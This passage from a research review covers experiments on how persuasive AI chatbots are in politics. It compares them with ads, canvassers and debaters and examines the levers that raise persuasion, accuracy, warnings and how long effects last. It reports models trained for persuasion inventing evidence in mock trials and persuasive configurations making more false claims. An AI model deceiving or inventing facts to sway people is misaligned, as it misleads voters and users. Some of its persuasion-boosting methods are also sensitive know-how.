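Taking the two studies together, Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. In March 2026 they reported that newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements. On college fees, though, the chatbots in the first of the newer experiments, run in August 2025, had the same average effect as the chatbot in Study 2, 20.3 percentage points. The advertisements had an effect of 13.5 points, compared with 19.1 in Study 2. The samples were different, so the comparison between the two experiments is weak evidence, but on this issue the evidence that chatbots are more persuasive than advertisements is stronger than the evidence that chatbots improved.

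The earlier prompt may also have made Claude less persuasive by limiting each reply to under 60 words, so that the exchange would feel like a normal conversation. That is close to the length at which AI lost its lead over debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Chen and colleagues did not test longer replies at the time, so the tie may partly reflect the word limit rather than the model's ability.

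### Trained and motivated opponents

An advertisement cannot answer objections, so being more persuasive than one does not show that a chatbot argues better than a person. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with live human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. The AI models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, were told to persuade by providing information.

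The table shows each class of human persuader, its effect compared with a neutral chat, and the AI's lead over that class. The units are points on the 100-point scale, though Hackenburg and colleagues call them percentage points.

| Persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None; £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
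| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top performers among 1,154 tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice; £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | About eight further hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, and could earn prizes of up to £1,000 plus a bonus for each conversation. AI was still more persuasive than the debaters, by 4.6 points when Hackenburg and colleagues pooled the experiments and by 6.0 points when they used only the AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34%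 after talking with humans, depending on the group of human persuaders.

A few people could be much more persuasive than the average, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, four points below the AI average. To allow for luck, these estimates were adjusted by moving extreme results towards the class average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by more than the usual margin of error, but chance alone would have produced about sixteen.

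### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back and gave them a coaching tool, because chess players have improved by studying programs that beat them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its prompt, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After two four-hour sessions they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Eight hours is not long to unlearn a style of argument, and although coaching seems to have narrowed the gap a little, it did not enable any of the debaters to match the AI.

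Delaying the AI's replies and limiting their length worked much better. The debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI's much longer replies arrived in under a second. With both restrictions in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. Despite the delay, the conversations still averaged more than six exchanges.

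The word limit took some care, because the models did not reliably obey it. The researchers reset each model's target every day to correct for earlier overshooting or undershooting:

**next target = (goal − share of sample collected × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)**

If a model's replies had averaged 57 words halfway through the experiment and the goal was 51, its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5 = 45 words. In the end, the replies averaged 55 words, close to the debaters' own average.

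### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI had been using the extra words to give more information. An automated system counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure known as claim density. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Participants rated the slowed AI nearly 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only six or seven points lower for enjoyment and for making them feel understood. Participants also found the slowed AI more human.

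Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans after adjusting for the number of claims. The total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

This is good evidence that information matters, but it doesn't show why. The researchers randomly assigned length and speed together, not the number of claims. Long messages that arrive instantly may also persuade by giving people less opportunity to think of objections, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. The number of claims also doesn't easily explain why the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, but that was only 1.6 extra claims, for a total of about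 five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many, so something else in the debaters' arguments must have made up the difference.

A competing explanation is that AI is more persuasive because it sounds more confident. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared a model with ordinary people paid to persuade, and linked the model's advantage to its more confident style. Hackenburg and colleagues found no such link. Their AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, and its lead remained after they adjusted for these words. In the earlier experiment, the model also became less persuasive over successive interactions, while the humans did not, so measuring a single conversation may miss this decline.

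### From attitudes to donations

People can tell a researcher that they have changed their minds without giving anything up. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Participants first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI about something non-political. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity. The researchers instructed Claude to explain with concrete facts what a donation achieves.

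Compared with the control group, people who had talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who had talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more. The AI increased both the share of people who gave and the average gift among those who did. This shows that AI can change behavior as well as survey answers. Donating this money is quite different from voting, however, because it was a small windfall and few people have firm loyalties for or against Save the Children.

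Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all fourteen questions about how their partner had persuaded them. Because the AI led on every question, the ratings are probably weak evidence about technique. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, which is another reason not to substitute ratings for measured effects.

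### Combining the earlier experiments

These results seem to conflict with an earlier meta-analysis. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined twelve comparisons between models and humans from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. It found that models and humans were about equally persuasive, with an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

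The mix of studies in the average explains most of the conflict. Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies only up to 22 May 2025, so the newest model they covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five of the twelve comparisons involved GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven used a single message rather than a conversation. Two relied on readers' ratings of persuasiveness. Two others were the experiments by Chen and colleagues, which supplied nearly half of all participants, so the meta-analysis provides little independent confirmation that the 2025 verdict was right.

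The results also varied widely. Hölbling and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. When they considered the model, topic and format together, conversations appeared to favour AI more than single messages did. But they had only twelve data points to estimate the effects of all three, and they warn that the pattern may be an accident of the small sample. Their result describes the models of 2021 to early 2025 reasonably well, but it is weak evidence about the models people use now.

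### Choosing a fair human comparison

Chatbots were at first about as persuasive as advertisements and later more persuasive. They were also more persuasive than canvassers and debaters, but these comparisons are useful for different questions. Advertisements are the right comparison for deciding whether a campaign should move money from advertising to chatbots. A chatbot holds someone's attention for several minutes and an advertisement for 30 seconds, so the comparison doesn't isolate persuasive skill, but it doesn't need to, because a campaign cares about how many votes it gets for its money.

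Canvassers are a better comparison for chatbots if the question is whether software could replace campaign workers, but the channel then matters a great deal. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) distinguishes the ability of a median person from that of a median professional at their own task, and both from peak human ability. Canvassers normally work face to face, so typing to a stranger is not quite their own task. Hackenburg and colleagues also prevented everyone from pasting text, to keep humans from using AI, whereas volunteers who text voters can often paste in prepared answers. The study's result applies best to a campaign that already persuades people by text, and least to one that knocks on doors.

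The comparison with debaters comes closer to showing how AI performs against the best humans, at least at using facts quickly. Few campaigns employ world champions, so it is weak evidence of what AI would displace today, but it is relevant to whether better training would let people keep up. Hackenburg and colleagues did not compare AI with politicians, experienced salespeople, or people whom the listener already trusts, such as a friend or a family doctor.

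If the threat is a popular chatbot with secret instructions, the right comparison is with the same chatbot without those instructions, because the user would have talked with the chatbot anyway.

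## What makes a chatbot more persuasive, and how accurate it stays

A test of one model with one prompt can miss the most persuasive combination. In November 2025, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 argue with Americans about immigration and the minimum wage. When they simply told it to persuade, its effect was 20.4 percentage points, the highest of the four models tested. When they told it to rely on facts and evidence, its effect was 11.0 points, the lowest of the four.

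*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the broadest test of what makes a chatbot more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated, from 0 to 100, their agreement with one of 707 political positions before and after a conversation with one of 19 models. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

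The table shows how much each change added to the effect, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Effect without it | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training (estimated) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Sending only the draft reply that a second model scores highest: open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same, with companies' closed models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
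| Giving the model information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |

### Model size and later training

Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns from an enormous amount of text, and researchers often measure its size by the computing power used in this stage. In post-training, developers shape how it behaves, for example by rewarding helpful answers. To isolate the effect of size, the levers study gave a set of open models identical post-training. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points to these models' persuasive effect.

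Among the models that companies had post-trained themselves, the estimated gain from scale was only 0.3 points and could have been zero. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, both of which were probably much larger. It also beat an August 2024 version by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The two versions were the same size, so the difference must come from what OpenAI did after pre-training. The researchers estimate that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

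That estimate extrapolates beyond the models tested and relies on outsiders' guesses about the size of closed models. But it fits an earlier experiment with single messages from 24 models, which Bocconi University summarised as showing that bigger models alone were unlikely to bring about an "AI persuasion apocalypse". The GPT-4o result is more useful to an assessor than the estimate because it shows that a company can make a chatbot considerably more persuasive, perhaps without meaning to, in an update that leaves its size unchanged. A test of last year's version may therefore not apply to this year's.

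### Training small open models to persuade

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade, in two ways. One was to have open models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

The other method left the chatbot unchanged and added a second model to choose its replies. The researchers trained this second model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a listener's opinion would move. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the second model scored them, and the listener saw only the highest-scoring one. The method helped companies' models much less than open ones, possibly because the drafts from companies' models were too similar for the choice to matter much.

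With this help, the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download from Meta, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Such a model can run on a good laptop, where its developer cannot see what it writes, ban the user or train it to refuse more requests. Safeguards on the leading chatbots therefore cannot fully control the risk, and an assessor who tests only those chatbots will miss some actors who could run a covert campaign.

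This method is harder to copy than the chatbot's size suggests. The model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o. The researchers trained it through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations, with real people's opinions measured before and after each one. A propagandist could presumably train an open model to choose the replies, but the study did not test this, and collecting the conversations would still be expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that worked on the study, treats such data as sensitive. Following an AISI policy, Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most transcripts from their later experiments with debaters, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

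### Prompting seven newer models

Changing a chatbot's prompt can make it more persuasive without any training. The levers study compared eight prompts, including a basic one that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective prompt told the model to provide facts and evidence, and its effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Prompts based on well-known persuasion techniques did less well, and two of them did worse than the basic prompt. One told the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, and the other to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing.

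Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt on newer models and found no overall benefit. They ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In the first, in August 2025, with 12,988 participants, chatbots beat the advertisement on college fees for illegal immigrants. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points, compared with the adjusted estimate of 5.9 for an advertisement. The second, in November, had 6,157 participants and no advertisement, and each chatbot argued against the participant's view. The models almost never declined to persuade. In the November experiment, Claude refused in one conversation and discussed both sides instead.

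The next table shows the effect of each model under each prompt, in percentage points, with both issues combined.

| Model | Experiment | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | August | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | November | 20.4 | 11.0 |
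| Gemini 3 | November | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

When Chen and colleagues combined the results from the two prompts, Claude came first in both experiments, GPT and Gemini were close together in the middle, and Grok was generally last. They describe this ranking as stable. It is fairly consistent across the two issues but not across the prompts, since GPT-5 moves from first place to last.

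In the debater experiments, Claude Opus models were the strongest persuaders, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave every model in their attitude experiments an information prompt, which may have exaggerated Claude's lead if that kind of prompt makes Claude more persuasive and GPT less so.

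Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt helped Claude and Grok and hurt GPT. The evidence that it hurt GPT is much stronger. GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 points in August, more than chance would easily produce, and GPT-5 lost even more in November. Claude and Grok each gained less than one point in August, well within the margin of error. They gained about three points in November, but those estimates are very imprecise because the effects differed so much between issues and sides.

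### Why the two studies disagree about information

The simplest explanation for the conflict is that the studies used different models. The levers study included no Claude or Gemini models, and its GPT models were older than the ones Chen and colleagues tested. A weakness shared by every GPT model cannot explain the conflict, because GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o benefited especially from the information prompt in the levers study. Something may have changed by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but neither study shows what.

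Chen and colleagues suggest another reason why their results differ from those of the candidate-choice experiments, in which Lin and colleagues tested the value of facts by forbidding the chatbot to use them. This unnatural restriction may make a chatbot argue worse in general, which would make facts look more important than they are. This does not explain the disagreement with the levers study, which added an instruction to use facts, as Chen and colleagues did.

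The choice of issues could also matter. Chen and colleagues used two of the most heavily debated issues in American politics, and many participants had probably already heard the main facts. The 707 British positions included many that people rarely discuss, so a new fact can more easily change an opinion on them. Newer chatbots also write a lot without being told to. In the November experiment, the chatbot wrote 757 words in a typical conversation, so the plain prompt may already have produced most of the useful information.

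To look for other causes, Chen and colleagues had one language model read samples of the conversations and propose strategies that might explain the results. A second model then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten of these strategies. Opinions shifted most in conversations with many calls to action, such as suggestions to sign a petition or phone a representative. Each extra point on the rating for calls to action was associated with a further shift of 0.38 on the five-point opinion scale. Rebutting the participant was associated with a smaller shift, and citing sources and numbers had almost no association with the size of the shift. GPT-5 with the plain prompt made unusually many calls to action.

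These associations do not show which strategies work, because the change of opinion may have caused the strategy. A chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who has just agreed with it, and to rebut someone who keeps objecting. The researchers did not randomly assign calls to action, and they warn against a causal reading. The result for sources is consistent with the findings on claim density, because a chatbot can make dozens of checkable claims without naming a source for any of them.

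An assessor can measure the risk without settling this dispute. A campaign would try several prompts and keep the one that worked best with its model, so the assessor should also test several and report the highest effect as well as the average.

### Personalization

Many people fear that chatbots will use personal data to find the argument that works best on each person, as campaigns do when they microtarget voters. Tailoring arguments this way is more persuasive only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose an economic argument moves half of voters by 10 points and the other half by 6, while a moral argument does the reverse. Using either argument on everyone moves voters by 8 points on average, and giving each voter the more effective one raises the average to 10. But if the economic argument works best on nearly everyone, using personal data to choose arguments adds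 almost nothing to the average effect.

The results of the levers study look more like the second case. The researchers tried personalizing the conversations in three ways. They gave the model each participant's initial opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations that included personal details such as age, gender, education, ideology and party, and had the model that chose replies take those details into account. On average, personalization added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. The researchers note that a gain this small could still matter across millions of people.

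A much larger figure comes from a 2025 debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of persuasion than human debaters without any. If the chance of persuasion were 50% to begin with, that would raise it to about 64%. The figure combines the benefit of the data with the benefit of using GPT-4. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the experiment and describes a consensus that personalization is decisive, but there is no such consensus. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites evidence that messages matched to people's personality or values can beat generic ones, alongside large studies in which microtargeting added little to a strong generic prompt.

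Any chatbot can adapt to what a person writes during the conversation, so the small gain in these experiments reflects only the benefit of knowing more about the person at the start. The experiments did not test a chatbot that had read months of someone's private conversations, though the provider of a popular chatbot could give it that access.

### Conversation or a fixed message

The levers study found that chatbots were clearly more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message. Conversation moved people 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5 and 2.9 points further with GPT-4o. The earlier experiment covered by PsyPost found no such advantage, but it was much smaller.

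The comparison doesn't show that the back-and-forth itself persuades people, because nine minutes of conversation contains far more material than 200 words. A long article might close part of the gap. Still, tests with one short text understate how persuasive a chatbot can be, as Chen and colleagues suspected in 2025, though they don't understate how persuasive a campaign of social media posts can be.

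### The cost in accuracy

The levers study also measured how accurate the models' claims were. An automated system extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a model with web search rated each for accuracy from 0 to 100. It rated 81% of them above 50, the study's threshold for counting a claim as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. However, according to the July 2025 preprint, all 198 messages came from the older version of GPT-4o, so the check does not cover the models that made the most errors.

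Accuracy mostly fell where persuasion rose. With the information prompt, only 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. That version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. Using a second model to choose replies made the open models 2.2 percentage points less accurate. Training them to imitate good conversations made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate, but not significantly more persuasive.

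The researchers then estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, prompt, training and use of personal data. The effect would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination, and about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. The chatbot would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%, so the number of inaccurate claims per conversation would rise from about one to about seven.

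The evidence suggests that lying does not make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, making more false ones was not associated with a larger effect. They also told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models become less accurate because, when they have to keep producing facts, they eventually run out of reliable ones and use weaker material.

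Rewarding a model for nothing but persuasion can produce worse results. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small open models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by another model. The researchers rewarded it almost entirely for the change in the juror's belief:

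**reward = juror's final belief in guilt − initial belief + a small bonus for correct formatting**

When a juror began with a 10% belief in guilt, training increased the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. For example, in an 1804 case, a man had killed another during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The model acting as prosecutor claimed, with no support in the evidence, that nobody had reported a ghost that night.

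Some of these inventions were probably errors rather than lies, because the models became worse during training at recognising their own false claims when Wei and colleagues asked about them directly. The most effective remedy combined instructions on fair persuasion with penalties for unfair methods. The experiment shows that a developer can make a model dishonest by rewarding successful persuasion, even without asking for dishonesty. The juror was also a model, so the experiment does not show whether people would believe the inventions.

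Listeners can't be relied on to catch the errors. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Accuracy varied widely between models in those experiments, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders.

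True claims may still have some advantage over false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models had relatively little success arguing for falsehoods when the listener was already confident of the truth. When the listener was unsure, true and false claims were equally persuasive. In one of the experiments, human persuaders did significantly better when arguing for the truth, but models did not. People probably consult chatbots most on questions they are unsure about, where true claims have the least advantage.

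### Labels, warnings and perceived bias

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does very little to weaken its effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages changed opinions by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between messages labeled as AI-written, labeled as human-written or left unlabeled. This held even though 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it. Some earlier studies surveyed by Noels and colleagues found a penalty for AI-labeled messages, but several of them measured how people rated a message or its source, not whether opinions changed. Disguising the AI as a schoolteacher also made no difference in the first 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues.

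Warning people that a chatbot may have been prompted to persuade them works better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short text before they talked with a chatbot. The text explained that language models sometimes make unintentional mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one on housing policy and one on fifteen political questions, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warning cut the change in opinion by 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no significant benefit. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general.

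The 48% may be too high. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and averaged them. Their pooled estimate is that warnings reduced the shift by about 2 points, while people without a warning moved about 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. That ratio is also rough, because the two averages weight the experiments differently. It is fairly safe to say that the warnings reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

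Warnings are weak against covert persuasion because an operator who hides its purpose will not display one. People would have to learn what the warning says beforehand and remember it, whereas Orchinik and Rand's participants read it just before the conversation. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a 15-minute exercise, closer to a lesson than a warning, in which people play the part of a language model in training. It improved their knowledge of AI and made them less susceptible to persuasion. But the people whose knowledge improved most were not the ones who resisted best, so it is unclear why the exercise worked.

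Attacking a chatbot's neutrality also makes it less persuasive, and American politicians already do this. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources slanted towards the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's leaders. This reduced the average change in belief by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86 on a five-point scale. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. People who had seen the message also wrote more and argued back more.

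In a real election, opponents of a persuasive chatbot would probably accuse it of bias in this way, so experiments without such an accusation may overstate how persuasive the chatbot would be. But DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to stay truthful, and it was arguing for the consensus view among economists. The accusation therefore helped people keep mistaken beliefs, and it would presumably have worked whether or not ChatGPT was biased.

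## Whether the effect lasts and changes votes

Most of the effects so far are based on answers people gave minutes after a conversation. To estimate the effect on votes, an assessor has to know how much of it remains on election day and how changes in opinion translate into voting. The effect shrank over time in all four studies compared below. Changes in behavior are harder to predict from changes in opinion, because a conversation can get people to act without changing their minds.

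### How much remains after weeks and months

In four studies, researchers questioned people again weeks or months later. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 American presidential election. The other three studies looked at opinions on policies. The table compares the results, with effects in points on a 100-point scale, except for Chen and colleagues, who used a five-point scale.

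| Time since the conversation | Study | Persuader | Effect at first | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Hackenburg and colleagues (levers study) | GPT-4o | About 10 | 36–42% |
| 5 weeks | Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.363 | 57% |
| 5 weeks | Chen and colleagues | Teacher's video | 0.349 | 56% |
| Over 1 month | Lin and colleagues | Chatbots for Harris and Trump | 2.9 | 26–34% |
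| 5–10 months | Hackenburg and colleagues (debater experiments) | Several AI models | 12.9 | 14% |
| 5–10 months | Hackenburg and colleagues (debater experiments) | Human persuaders | 7.3 | 5% |

After about a month, between a quarter and a little over half of the effect remained. The range is partly due to the choice of measure. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of the chatbot's effect remained on the five-point scale. But the share of people who agreed with lower college fees for illegal immigrants rose by about 13 percentage points at first, and after five weeks the increase was only about 5 points, or 38% of the original effect. This share can fall faster because someone who moved from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" is no longer counted after slipping back one point.

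The range for Lin and colleagues comes from two analyses. Their preferred method measures how much of each person's immediate change remained at the follow-up, and it gives 34%. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups directly gives 26%, but that remaining effect could be due to chance. The researchers showed with simulations that their preferred method detects small lasting effects more reliably. However, it gives up some of the protection of random assignment, because people who changed their answers a lot may differ in other ways from those who didn't.

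The effects of the chatbot and the teacher's video faded at the same rate over five weeks, so fewer people remained persuaded but the same method was still better. Over a longer period, AI may have an advantage. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, the AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants got another £1 to keep or give away, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable for either the AI or the canvassers.

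### The assumed interval and the missing participants

An estimate of votes depends heavily on when the conversations take place. If a quarter of the changed opinions that last until the election become votes, the invented campaign that changed 10,000 opinions wins 1,000 votes when people talk with the chatbot a month before the election and 40% of the changes last. It wins 350 if they talk ten months before and 14% last, and 2,500 if they talk the evening before and nothing fades. The 2,500 is an upper limit, because none of these studies questioned people again after a day or a week, when much of the loss may happen.

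Assuming a constant rate of decay is a poor way to fill the gaps in the data. If 40% of the effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but the longest follow-up found 14%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that much of the effect fades quickly and the rest lasts a long time. Someone who controls a popular chatbot could also try to renew the effect with further conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repetition sustains the effect or adds to it.

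Dropout makes all these shares less certain. A third of the participants in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues did not answer the second survey. If the conversation had no lasting effect on any of them, the 5-point effect on college fees shrinks to about 3.3 points. Lin and colleagues made the same assumption about the 16% of their participants who did not return, and their estimate fell from 34% to 25%. The lasting effect could be even smaller if some of the missing people turned against the position they heard. In the debater experiments, about two-thirds of participants came back. They returned at similar rates whether they had talked with a person or an AI, and the AI's lead remained after several corrections for missing participants.

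### Candidate choice in three countries

Changing someone's opinion on a policy may not change their vote, so the experiments by Lin and colleagues on real candidates are more useful here. In the American experiment, 2,306 people first picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in choosing a president and explained why. They then had three rounds of conversation with a chatbot that knew their answers, could search the web, and was randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. Similar experiments followed before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people).

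In these experiments, a chatbot tried to persuade every participant, so the main results are gaps between people whose chatbots supported opposing candidates. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each caused half the gap. The table shows the gap in candidate preference, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the gap in the share of people who said they would vote for each candidate if the election were held that day. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots that could argue freely.

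| Election | Gap in preference (scale points) | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

News coverage has sometimes made the results sound larger or simpler than they are. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more in many cases. These voters started out on the other side, so they had the most room to move, and candidate preference was measured in points on a scale, not as a share of voters.

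It is also unclear whether participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. According to Nature Asia (2025), they did. But Lin and colleagues write that in the American experiment they told people beforehand that the AI was neutral, and explained afterwards that it had been instructed to persuade. If so, the American results come from people who did not get the kind of warning that weakened persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

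### Why the American effect was smaller

The most likely reason is that Americans had already made up their minds about Harris and Trump. One referee of the manuscript, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), noted that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics and that Trump is famous for inspiring strong opinions. Consistent with this, a statistical model based almost entirely on people's first answers explained 94% of the variation in their final preferences in the United States, compared with 79% in Poland and 80% in Canada.

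A difference in design explains a little of the contrast. Half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities, while the Canadian and Polish ones were about policy. The regression results imply a gap of about 2 points for the American conversations about personality and about 3.8 for those about policy, which is still far below 10.

An experiment in Massachusetts suggests that the size of the effect depends more on the contest than on the country. Lin and colleagues had chatbots discuss a ballot question on legalizing psychedelic drugs with about 500 people. Among those without extreme views, people who talked with the "yes" chatbot ended up 22.7 points more favourable on a 100-point scale than people who talked with the "no" chatbot. Strong opponents who talked with the "yes" chatbot ended up 14.8 points more favourable than strong opponents in a control group.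 These groups were small, with 99 strong opponents in all, so the figures are uncertain, but the effects are clearly larger than in the presidential experiment.

### Chatbots without facts, and which side was less accurate

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots not to use facts or evidence. The gap in preference fell from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a ban like this may overstate how much facts contribute. Withholding information about the participant from the chatbot had a much smaller effect in Poland, which could be due to chance. That agrees with the small benefit of personalization in the levers study.

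The pro-Trump chatbot made less accurate statements than the pro-Harris one. Another AI model with web search rated each statement for accuracy from 0 to 100, and it rated the pro-Trump chatbot 22.5 points lower. When 12 other models wrote opening replies to a sample of the same participants, their pro-Trump replies were also much less accurate. The chatbot for the right-wing candidate was also less accurate in Poland and Canada, but when the chatbots could use facts, the gap was about 6 points in Poland and only about 2 in Canada. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes the right-leaning chatbots as substantially more inaccurate across countries, but that description fits only the American result.

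Some of the American gap may reflect how the rating model scored opinions. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris as transparent and ethical, partly because the passage was subjective, and 20 to a passage defending Trump's education policy, partly because it left out criticisms. Such scores measure both one-sidedness and falsehood. Political bias in the ratings is a less likely explanation, since a group of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans agreed, on average, with the model's verdict on all 80 statements they checked.

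### From opinions to actions

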